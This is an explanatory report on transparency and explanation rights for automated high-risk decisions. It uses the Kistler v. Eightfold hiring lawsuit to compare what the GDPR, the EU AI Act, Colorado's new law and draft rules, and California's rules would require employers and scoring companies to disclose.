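# Algorithmic transparency standards for high-risk automated decisions, and the limits of explainability

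## What do transparency, explanation and accountability mean for an automated decision?

Algorithmic transparency is the disclosure of information about computer systems that score, rank or sort people, so that outsiders can check them, criticise them or step in. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients at risk, employers to shortlist applicants, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and insurers to set prices and review claims. A decision about a person is automated if it is based wholly or partly on a computed output. The term covers a recruiter's choice made after reading a computed ranking, as well as a refusal that no human reviews. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a system is "high-risk" if organisations use it in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring, or if it serves as a safety part of a regulated product.

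*State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023) traces the demand for disclosure back to arguments about web search engines around 2000. The term "algorithmic transparency" became popular in the mid-2010s, when Nicholas Diakopoulos of the University of Maryland studied how journalists could investigate algorithms. In 2019, Jobin and colleagues surveyed 84 prominent AI strategy documents and found that 73 mentioned transparency or explainability, as O'Shaughnessy (2023) notes in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*. There is less agreement on what transparency means. Some of the work reviewed in *State of the Evidence* treats accountability as a part of transparency, while other work treats transparency as one means of achieving accountability.

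### One application, from data to refusal

On December 17, 2025, Erin Kistler, a product manager with about 19 years' experience and a degree in computer science, applied through PayPal's website for two senior product jobs. The application form's web address included "eightfold.ai/careers". Eightfold AI is a Californian company that sells software for evaluating applicants. Kistler got no interview or offer, and in January 2026 she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, quotes Eightfold's marketing, privacy policy and engineering blog at length, so it describes in unusual detail how such a system works. It is also one side's account, and its claims about Kistler are allegations.

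Eightfold is the developer here, the party that builds or supplies the system (EU law calls the developer the provider). PayPal is the deployer, the party that uses the system to decide about people. The decision-maker is the recruiter who receives the system's output and decides, and Kistler is the affected person.

The chain begins with data. Kistler knew what she had typed into the form, but the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold combined such applications with the employer's internal records, professional data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, its own store of career histories, and inferences about an applicant's attitudes and abilities. They also allege that it collected social media profiles, location data and cookies. Eightfold spokesperson Kurt Foeller disputed this, telling Fortune (2026) that the tool "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers"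 and does not scrape social media. Eightfold can check which account is right for Kistler's file, but Kistler says she had no way to do so.

The next component is the model, which an Eightfold engineer has described in three steps. A large language model first turns the job description and the résumé into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A machine-learning engineer at a fintech company and a data scientist at an insurer can be placed close together although their titles differ. The software then computes features that are easier to name: overlap in skills, fit of seniority, resemblance between the hiring company and the applicant's past employers, the likelihood that the applicant would join such a company, and resemblance to the hiring manager and to high performers in the same job. Finally, it combines these into a prediction, using tens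 of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes, including who got an interview, an offer or a job. A high prediction of "success" is therefore partly a prediction that earlier recruiters would have picked this person, which is not quite the same as predicting that the person would do the job well. Eightfold holds the model and the data behind it.

The result is a match score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Eightfold describes it as a measure of fit between a candidate and a job "as specified by the calibration of the job position", not as a rating of the person. The score therefore depends partly on the employer's settings, so the developer and the deployer each have part of the information needed to explain it. Kistler does not know her score. Her lawyers could allege only "upon information and belief" that Eightfold scored her at all, a phrase lawyers use for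 a claim their client cannot yet support from direct knowledge.

Someone then has to turn the score into a refusal. The plaintiffs describe no fixed pass mark. They allege that employers typically read only the highly ranked applications and often discard the rest before any human looks at them. On that account, the threshold may just be the point at which a recruiter stopped reading. Only the deployer could know where that was, and it may have kept no record. The deployer also holds any evidence of a human decision, such as whether anyone at PayPal opened Kistler's file.

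Finally, Kistler says she received no separate notice that a third party would report on her, and no copy of any report before the refusal. In a statement quoted by HR Brew (2026), she said it felt as if "an unseen force is stopping me from being fairly considered".

### Transparency, explanation and justification

Kistler's complaint is first about transparency, which means disclosing information about a system, its use or its results to a stated audience. Diakopoulos originally listed five things that an organisation might disclose: the people behind the system, the data, the model, the results with their error rates, and "algorithmic presence", the fact that an algorithm is in use. Kistler says she was not told even that an algorithm was in use, and that her only clue was a fragment of a web address.

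An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output or why someone made a particular decision, which is narrower than transparency. A company can be very transparent without giving one. If Eightfold published its error rates and every source of its training data, Kistler would still not know why she ranked where she did.

How a decision is explained depends on the model. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Suppose an employer gave one point for every two years of experience and two for a relevant degree, and interviewed everybody with eight points or more. A rejected applicant with seven points could redo the sum and find any mistake in it. Nobody can check an opaque model this way, so engineers run a separate method after the model has given its output to produce a post hoc explanation, such as a list of the inputs that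 counted most. Unlike the points table, which is the model itself, this list only describes the model and may describe it wrongly.

A justification, unlike an explanation, gives reasons why a decision was lawful or right. Suppose an applicant for a product manager job scored low because her past employers bore little resemblance to the hiring company. That explanation could be accurate, and she could still ask why the difference should count against her. A convincing justification can also omit the actual cause of a decision. An employer might defend a refusal by pointing to a stronger candidate, when the applicant was refused because nobody read past the first page of the ranking.

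### Who needs the information, and for what

Eightfold's engineer calls the final step of the match score "fast explainable inference". The step may well be explainable to Eightfold's customers, but Kistler says she received no explanation. Information that is valuable to one audience can be useless to another because they need it for different purposes.

An affected person needs to know that an automated system played a part, to spot errors in the data, and to decide whether to contest the result or change something before applying again. For this they need information about their own case in plain words, and the model's overall accuracy helps little.

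The decision-maker has to judge, often within minutes, whether to trust, question or override an output. A recruiter would want to know where the system tends to fail. A warning that it handles career changers badly, for example, would be more useful than a list of reasons attached to every score.

Regulators and courts look for breaches of rules, and many breaches are invisible in any single case. A system could give each rejected applicant a plausible reason while rejecting one group far more often than another. These bodies need test results across many decisions, documents on how the developer built the system, and records good enough to reconstruct what happened.

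The public, including journalists and researchers, has to settle the broader question of whether anyone should use such a system for this purpose at all. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, whose work Valderrama and colleagues discuss, set the standard for this audience at "knowledge sufficient to approve or disapprove of the algorithm's performance".

Most explanation techniques were not designed for any of these people. O'Shaughnessy points out that machine-learning engineers often build them for other engineers, who use them to find faults in their own models, and that even data scientists lack a reliable way to choose when two techniques disagree. Critics whom O'Shaughnessy cites also warn that giving affected people an explanation can shift the burden of putting things right onto them.

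### Three sources of opacity

Disclosure also has to fit the reason a system is opaque. Jenna Burrell distinguished three such reasons in 2016, and Valderrama and colleagues take up her scheme.

One is deliberate secrecy. The match score is an example, if the plaintiffs are right that Eightfold guards its algorithms closely. A legal duty to disclose can remedy secrecy, and the disclosure need not be public. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University argues that independent experts should be able to inspect a system and check that it follows the rules. Brauneis and Goodman likewise think that companies can disclose what matters and keep their trade secrets, since the public often learns little from source code. Owners have some good reasons for secrecy, because people can game a published scoring rule and training data contains other people's records. Where owners refuse all access, journalists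 have sometimes worked out how a system behaves by reverse engineering it.

A system can also be opaque because its audience lacks technical skill. If a city posted the full code of its benefits system online, a claimant who cannot read code would learn nothing from it, and neither would most judges. Publishing more technical material would not help. The claimant needs a plain-language account or an expert to read the code for them.

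The hardest case is complexity, where the calculation is too large for a person to follow. Eightfold advertises more than 50 variables in its scoring, and some of them rely on embeddings whose individual numbers have no everyday meaning. Even a skilled engineer with full access to the model could probably not tell from reading it why one applicant got 3.5 and another 3. Publishing the model or explaining it in plain language would not solve this. A deployer can instead choose an interpretable model, rely on post hoc explanations, or have someone test how the model behaves over many cases. A single system may well have all three kinds of opacity, in which case it would still be too complex to understand after the secrecy ended.

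### What accountability adds

Even if someone overcame all of this and gave Kistler a true and readable account of her score, there might still be nobody accountable for it. Much of the writing on algorithms uses a definition from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European government. Accountability, on this definition, is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences if the forum judges against it. A forum can be a court, an audit office, a parliament, a professional tribunal or a single person, such as a superior or a journalist.

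The definition excludes an account that the actor is free to withhold, or one addressed to nobody in particular. The consequences can be informal. Bovens includes bad publicity, and allows for ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but are good at securing redress. But some consequence must be possible, because that separates accountability from the "non-committal provision of information". Bovens considers transparency necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since information can be public without any particular forum examining it.

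Explanation is only one part of accountability. A letter truthfully listing the reasons would give Kistler an explanation, but it would not oblige PayPal or Eightfold to answer her questions, and nobody would have to act on her judgment of their answers. A court can demand answers and impose a remedy, and Kistler is trying to bring Eightfold before one with her lawsuit. When developers use explanations internally, they have the power to act on them but answer to nobody else. O'Shaughnessy, drawing on Metcalf and colleagues, observes that the developer produces the information, judges it and decides what to do about it, and no outsider can force a change.

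It can also be hard to say who the actor is. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. Eightfold built the model in Kistler's case, while PayPal would have set up the job profile and decided how far down the list to read. The plaintiffs sued Eightfold alone. Another developer, Workday, must face applicants' claims that its software unlawfully screened them out at other companies, as Claims Journal reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Suing the developer makes sense when one product serves many employers, but it leaves the deployer's choice of threshold largely unexamined. Bovens considers it morally best to hold each individual answerable for their own contribution, but a forum can do that only if it can establish who did what,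 which for a match score requires records from at least two companies.

Arguments about automated decisions often confuse three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is what the law requires a developer or deployer to disclose, which is disputed in Kistler's case. Eightfold, which moved the suit to federal court, argues that the plaintiffs rely on a statute written for "a materially different industry", according to MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026). That statute is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law on the reports that companies sell about consumers. The second question is whether a disclosure is true. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed, and a timely, plainly worded notice can still give the wrong reasons. The third is whether disclosure changes anything, such as whether a recruiter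 overrules a bad score, an applicant gets an error corrected, or a court orders a remedy. A victory for the plaintiffs would give applicants a chance to dispute their data, but Pauline Kim, who teaches employment law at Washington University, called the resulting transparency "likely not enough to ensure the fairness of these systems", Built In reports.

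## What must the person affected by an automated decision be told?

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Newer laws in the European Union, Colorado and California extend some version of that duty to jobs, housing, insurance and other fields. They differ in how large a part the computer must play before the duty applies, and in what the person receives, which can be the reasons for the decision, the data behind it, or little more than a notice that a system took part.

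### Reasons for a credit refusal

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must tell an applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that refuses must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. These must be the "principal" reasons, and the lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant missed a qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the lender must give the reasons it actually used, even if one of them, such as the age of a car, looks odd to the applicant. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a reason counted against the applicant, so it may write only "length of residence".

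A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor, so a lender can find the reasons for a denial by subtracting the applicant's points from a baseline. The commentary accepts two baselines: the average points of applicants who only just passed, or the average of all applicants. Suppose someone earns 10 points for length of employment and 15 for existing debt. If applicants who only just passed average 20 and 28, the bigger shortfall is on debt. If all applicants average 32 and 30, it is on employment. Either answer would be lawful, so even a simple, readable model has no single correct list of reasons. A complex model has no points to subtract, so a lender using one needs a separate method to produce the list.

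The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the statute behind Kistler's lawsuit against Eightfold, mostly covers the data used in a decision. A company that refuses someone credit, insurance or a job because of a report from a consumer reporting agency must name the agency and tell the person that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. If the company used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors behind it. An employer must give the person the report before acting on it, but the act does not require the employer to say why it refused them.

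In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, wrote that a lender could not lawfully use a complex model for credit decisions if it could not give specific and accurate reasons for the model's refusals. In a 2023 circular, the bureau warned lenders against just ticking the closest reason on its sample form. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of their spending would probably need to give more detail than "purchasing history".

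The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, so it is no longer publicly committed to the reading they set out. The act and Regulation B did not change. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, and a court could still adopt the bureau's reading.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers every sector, and its duties fall mainly on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the controller relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give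 their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people who make an access request to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap, because a company could put a human at the end of the process and argue that the human had decided. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a version of this argument after a lender received a negative score from it and refused someone a loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

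In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced the score, would have owed the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

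### A phone contract for ten euros a month

SCHUFA settled who must explain an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what they must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had found her not creditworthy enough.

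CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her, which was a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this information insufficient, and the court's decision became final.

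The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had already done enough, although it had given CK no more information since the ruling. CK challenged the city before the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the information the company had disclosed, including the score, showed her to have very good credit. The assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The company had apparently not explained the calculation that led to the refusal.

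The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data used to build each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company gave her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data earned the same value

The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so she could check whether the explanation was accurate. The list would have involved other people's data. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required the company to disclose this much, and what should happen if the information was a trade secret.

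In February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian ruling that CK was trying to enforce, the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Lawyers had disputed this for years, partly because the GDPR mentions an explanation only in its preamble. However complex the calculation, the controller must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used.

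The Court did not adopt the expert's list. A complex formula would not satisfy Article 15(1)(h), nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. This suggestion was made to one court about one kind of profiling, so controllers can't assume that a counterfactual will always be enough. If CK were told that she would have passed had she been five years older, the explanation would be short and clear and might alert her to age discrimination, but it would leave out everything else that lowered her score.

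The words "actually applied" are probably the most important in the judgment, because they legally require the explanation to be faithful to the calculation used. A clear description of some other calculation would not be enough. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it arrived at the assessment that led to the refusal, including why this differed from the favourable result it had shown CK. But CK would have had trouble telling whether the explanation was faithful. She could check her own data under the general right of access and obtain the credit profile itself. The list of other people's scores was also meant to let her test the explanation, but the Court did not give her a right to it.

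The Court held that a controller who believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. The drawback is that the person depends on an authority with the time and skill to examine a scoring model. In CK's case, the Viennese authority had found an explanation adequate even though it contradicted the refusal.

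The EU may soon amend these articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a data-protection omnibus, a package that changes several laws at once. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which controllers may make automated decisions, and confirm that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal would also let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. That might affect a rejected applicant who wants evidence for an employment claim. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position may differ from the Commission's on any of these points, and the current articles apply until the Council and the European Parliament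 agree on a text.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

CK could use the GDPR because no human had meaningfully assessed her. But many applicants are refused by a person who has seen a score, and Article 86 of the AI Act is mainly for them. The text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, consolidated to July 2026, has several elements that each limit the right to an explanation.

Any affected person can exercise the right against the deployer, so a job applicant would ask the employer, not the company that built the software. The right applies only if the deployer took the decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. This wording is much broader than "solely" and would cover a recruiter who reads a score and then makes up her own mind, at least if the score formed part of the basis for her decision.

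Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation only if the system appears in Annex III, the act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. The article excludes critical infrastructure systems (point 2 of the list). The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The words "they consider" should mean that applicants don't have to prove the harm to get an explanation.

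Someone who meets these conditions can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". To explain the system's role, an employer would presumably have to disclose whether the score removed people automatically, set the order in which a recruiter read the files, or was one factor among several. The "main elements" are those of the decision, not the model, so an employer could plausibly comply by stating that it refused an applicant because of limited management experience and a low match score, without explaining why the score was low. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, by contrast, the person can ask how the system used their data to reach the result. Article 86 also sets no deadline for the reply and gives no right to have the decision reviewed.

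Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. If a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, the person uses the GDPR. It can be unclear which provision applies, because after SCHUFA a score can count as an automated decision even though a human at another company acted on it. An applicant who does not know how heavily the recruiter relied on a score would be wise to cite both.

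People can't request an explanation of a system they don't know about, so Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when they are subject to one, even if the system only assists a human. The EU has postponed this duty and related rules for these systems to December 2027. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter, but it depends on a classification in the postponed rules, so it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on it before then.

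### Colorado's "materially influence" test

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers (Byte Back, 2026), but it never took effect. In May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a narrower law about disclosure and individual rights. The new law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

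The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date. The state's Department of Law published a draft in August 2026 and a renumbered interim draft on October 6. Notices after a refusal moved from Rule 6 to Rule 7, and individual rights moved from Rule 7 to Rule 8, so anyone citing a rule number has to say which draft it comes from.

Most of the act applies only if a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a de minimis (negligible) factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "de minimis". Standard 1 would exclude an output only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental. Standard 2 would exclude any output that was not a substantial factor, which can be the case if other, independent factors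 played a significantly larger role. If a match score counted for a fifth of a hiring decision and interviews counted for the rest, Standard 1 would almost certainly cover the score, but Standard 2 might not.

Under both versions, an output was presumed to have influenced the decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it or someone used it to screen what the decision-maker saw, and it was consistent with the outcome. The deployer could then produce evidence to the contrary. Under Standard 1, a recruiter could show that she had recorded her own judgment before she saw the score. Under Standard 2, the employer would show that the recruiter had independently reviewed other substantial information that supported the outcome, and that she had the knowledge and authority to decide.

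Rule 6.1 of the October draft uses Standard 2 and keeps the presumption. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this "conflates correlation with causation". A skilled reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool will trigger the presumption every time. Employers might then see less point in paying for human review. The federation had already raised the causation problem against Standard 1 in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*.

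It's true that agreement alone doesn't show influence, but the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. The employer knows what the recruiter saw and when, while a refused applicant has no evidence. A better objection is that Standard 2 accepts proof that a recruiter read a résumé. This shows that she could have formed an independent view, but the score may have influenced how she read it. A judgment recorded before she saw the score would be far more convincing. The October draft also accepts other evidence from the time of the decision, so employers could still keep such a record.

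Consumer groups think the drafts are too lenient. In October 2026, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay filed joint comments identifying provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". The materiality test is a likely loophole. The law firm ZwillGen says the act has no blanket exclusion for decisions with human review, but thinks a company might argue that its system has no material influence if a human reviews every output alongside the inputs and exercises independent judgment.

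### What a refused person in Colorado would receive

A deployer covered by the act must give notice before it uses the system, though a prominent public notice or link is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's part in it. It must also explain how to get further details and how to use the rights to correction and human review. Unlike Article 86, the act requires this even if the person does not ask for it.

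The act itself does not mention reasons. The requirement to give them comes from the draft rules, beginning with the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. Rule 6.4 requires the "principal reason(s)" for the outcome and, in words close to Regulation B, rejects a reference to internal standards or policies as insufficient. If a reason rests on an inference, the deployer must identify the inference and the data behind it. In the department's example, an employer who turns down an applicant after inferring their socioeconomic status from their employment history and location must tell them so. The deployer must also disclose any score on which a reason rests. A landlord who charges a double deposit because of a predicted risk of property damage would have to tell the tenant that they scored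 82 out of 100, based on their rental history and credit score.

A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would also be in breach of Rule 6.4. The federal consumer bureau took much the same position on credit models in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025. The draft extends it to hiring, housing and insurance. Elsewhere the draft is undemanding. It treats "the applicant's health condition information" as a sufficiently specific reason, though an applicant told this would not know which condition or record had counted against them.

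The department also wants deployers to name the sources of their data, such as a particular data broker, court or former employer. Rule 7.6 of the October draft keeps this requirement and presumes that deployers know where their suppliers got the data. Crenshaw argues that the act requires only "types, categories, and sources", and that the word "categories" would be unnecessary if deployers had to name every source. That reading is weak because a credit score is a category of data and the bureau that supplied it is a source. A person who wants to correct a false record also needs to know who holds it.

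The complaint about feasibility is stronger. The act limits this duty to what the deployer receives from the developer, which is hard to reconcile with presuming that the deployer knows its suppliers' own sources.

Trade secrets get more protection in Colorado than in the EU. A deployer may withhold them if it tells the person it has done so, and the act does not require it to submit them to a court or regulator first. In August the department proposed requiring developers, at least, to cite their legal authority for withholding and find a way to convey the required information without revealing the secret.

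### Correction and human review in Colorado

Under the act a person can correct factual errors in the data but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", though both drafts would let them see their score. So an applicant could not demand that an employer change a match score of 2 to a 4, but she could have the employer add the missing degree that had lowered it. Under the August draft the employer would then have to run the decision again with the corrected data and send her the result. If the data had come from somebody else and the employer had no documents to support it, her word that it was wrong would be enough.

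Crenshaw asks the department to let deployers disclose the categories of data behind a score instead of the score, because outsiders could use scores to reverse-engineer a model. One person's score reveals very little about a model, though a fraudster who submitted many applications could learn more. The October draft also gives deployers only 15 days to list every third party that holds relevant data they don't have, and businesses want 45 days.

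The act defines "meaningful human review" in fairly specific terms. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. Crenshaw, complaining that the October draft is too prescriptive, describes the act as requiring only a trained person with authority to override. That description omits the conditions that do most to stop a reviewer from just confirming the score.

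The August draft went further than the act. Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be someone other than the original decision-maker or their subordinates, and would have to work without help from an automated system. The reviewer would have to finish within 45 days and give reasons specific to the evidence, "not a recitation" of the system's general logic. The deployer would also have to record what evidence was available and why the reviewer upheld or changed the decision.

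People have the right to a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft lists factors for deciding what is reasonable, including the harm to the person, the cost of a review and the deployer's size. It presumes that a review is reasonable if the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. In one example, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because of past violations, although earlier investigations had cleared the tenant of some of them. The software never had that information, so checking the software would achieve nothing, and the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence.

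In another example, a store refuses a shopper a credit card. The reviewer can stop after confirming that the software worked and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold. This seems hard to reconcile with the act's condition that a reviewer consider the primary evidence. The shopper would learn that the store applied its rule correctly, but not whether the rule was right for them.

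Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a deployer 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless it was knowing or repeated, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. At a hearing on October 26, groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about the short time to prepare and about conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind it.

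### California and elsewhere

California's rules take effect for these systems on the same day as Colorado's but cover far fewer of them, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. The technology must also "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to decide without human involvement.

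The rules define human involvement with a three-part test. The human must understand what the output means and how to use it, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that review. A recruiter who approves every ranking without looking further would fail this test, so the rules would apply. If the recruiter meets all three requirements, the rules don't cover the decision, and the applicant loses both the notice and the right to appeal.

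Where the rules do apply, they require businesses to disclose more before the decision than Colorado's do. The business must give notice when or before it collects the information. The notice must explain which categories of information affect the output, how the business uses the output, what part a human plays, and what happens to people who opt out. After the decision, a person can ask for the specific output about them, the parameters that produced it, and an explanation of how the business used it.

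The business must also let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. There is an exception for hiring tools that the employer uses solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, provided they work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

Other countries have adopted different parts of this package. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule. Organisations may make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they inform people and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. From December 10, 2026, Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially assist. They don't have to explain individual decisions there. South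 Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, entitles affected people to a clear explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible.

### One refused applicant under four laws

Suppose 400 people apply for a job through software like Eightfold's. The software scores one applicant 2 out of 5 and ranks her 212th. The recruiter reads the first 40 files, invites six people and sends everyone else a standard refusal. The table shows what each law would give her, assuming it covers the employer and the relevant provisions are in force.

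| Law | Does it apply? | What would she learn? | What could she do next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Probably, since nobody assessed her and the ranking decided who got read | On request: her data, probably her score, and how the system used her data to reach it | Seek human intervention, give her view and contest the refusal |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, to the extent that the GDPR does not already give her this right | On request: the role of the ranking and the main elements of the refusal | Nothing further under Article 86 |
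| Colorado, with the draft rules | Yes, by presumption, because the ranking screened what the recruiter saw | Within 30 days, unasked: the system's role, the principal reasons and any score behind them. On request: named data sources | Correct her data and seek a human review, if commercially reasonable |
| California | Probably, since no human analysed her result | Before use: how the system works. On request: her output and the parameters behind it | Opt out or appeal, unless the hiring exception applies |

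Colorado looks the most generous, but its August draft may let some employers leave out the reasons for a refusal. In one of the draft's examples, an employer picks 10 candidates from 87 using a system that draws on a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The employer can send the other 77 the federal notice with some Colorado information added, instead of a separate notice. The added information includes data sources and individual rights but not the principal reasons, which the federal act doesn't require from employers either. If Kistler's lawyers persuade a court that match scores are consumer reports, applicants would gain a federal right to see and dispute the report, but under the August wording those in Colorado might lose the right to be told why they were refused.

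California's hiring exception may not help this employer, because Eightfold's software arguably assesses more than an applicant's ability to do the job. Eightfold's own engineer says it estimates both how well her skills fit and how likely she is to join the hiring company.

Suppose the recruiter did open the applicant's file, saw the score of 2 beside the résumé, read for two minutes and rejected her. Article 86 would still apply if the score was part of the basis for the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR would apply only if the recruiter had drawn strongly on the score. If Article 22 did not apply, the applicant could still get her data but might not get an explanation of the logic. In Colorado the employer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter had independently weighed the résumé. In California the rules would not apply if the recruiter understood the score, analysed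 it with the rest of the file and had the authority to decide.

Those two minutes could therefore deprive the applicant of most of what she is entitled to in the table, and only the employer has evidence of whether they amounted to a real review. She would have to challenge the employer's account of the recruiter's reasoning before she could find out anything about how the software reached its result.

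## What must be disclosed to users of the system, regulators and the public?

Even under the most generous of these laws, a rejected applicant sees very little of the system that scored her. The EU's AI Act requires more disclosure to deployers, regulators and the public. The developer of a high-risk system must write instructions for the deployer and a technical file for regulators, and must build the system to keep logs. Some deployers must assess how the system could affect people's rights, and a public database will list the systems on sale. These duties do not apply yet, and most of the technical standards that should fill in the details are unfinished.

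### Instructions for the deployer

Under Article 13, a developer must design a high-risk system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions for use, which have to cover:

- the system's intended purpose and its tested level of accuracy
- foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
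- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people
- where applicable, its technical ability to provide information that helps explain an output
- the arrangements for human oversight, and how to collect and read the logs

For a match score like Eightfold's, the instructions to employers should state what a score of 2 out of 5 predicts, how often such predictions are wrong, and for which applicants. If the developer had tested the software mainly on engineers, a recruiter who knew this would have good reason to distrust a nurse's score.

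It is unclear whether a developer could satisfy Article 13 with an opaque model and a good manual. One argument for requiring an explainable model is that the article's opening words concern how the developer designs the system, and a manual written afterwards doesn't change the design. Under Article 14, on human oversight, the people in charge of a system should also be able to "correctly interpret" its output, and a recruiter arguably can't interpret a score of 2 without knowing what lowered it.

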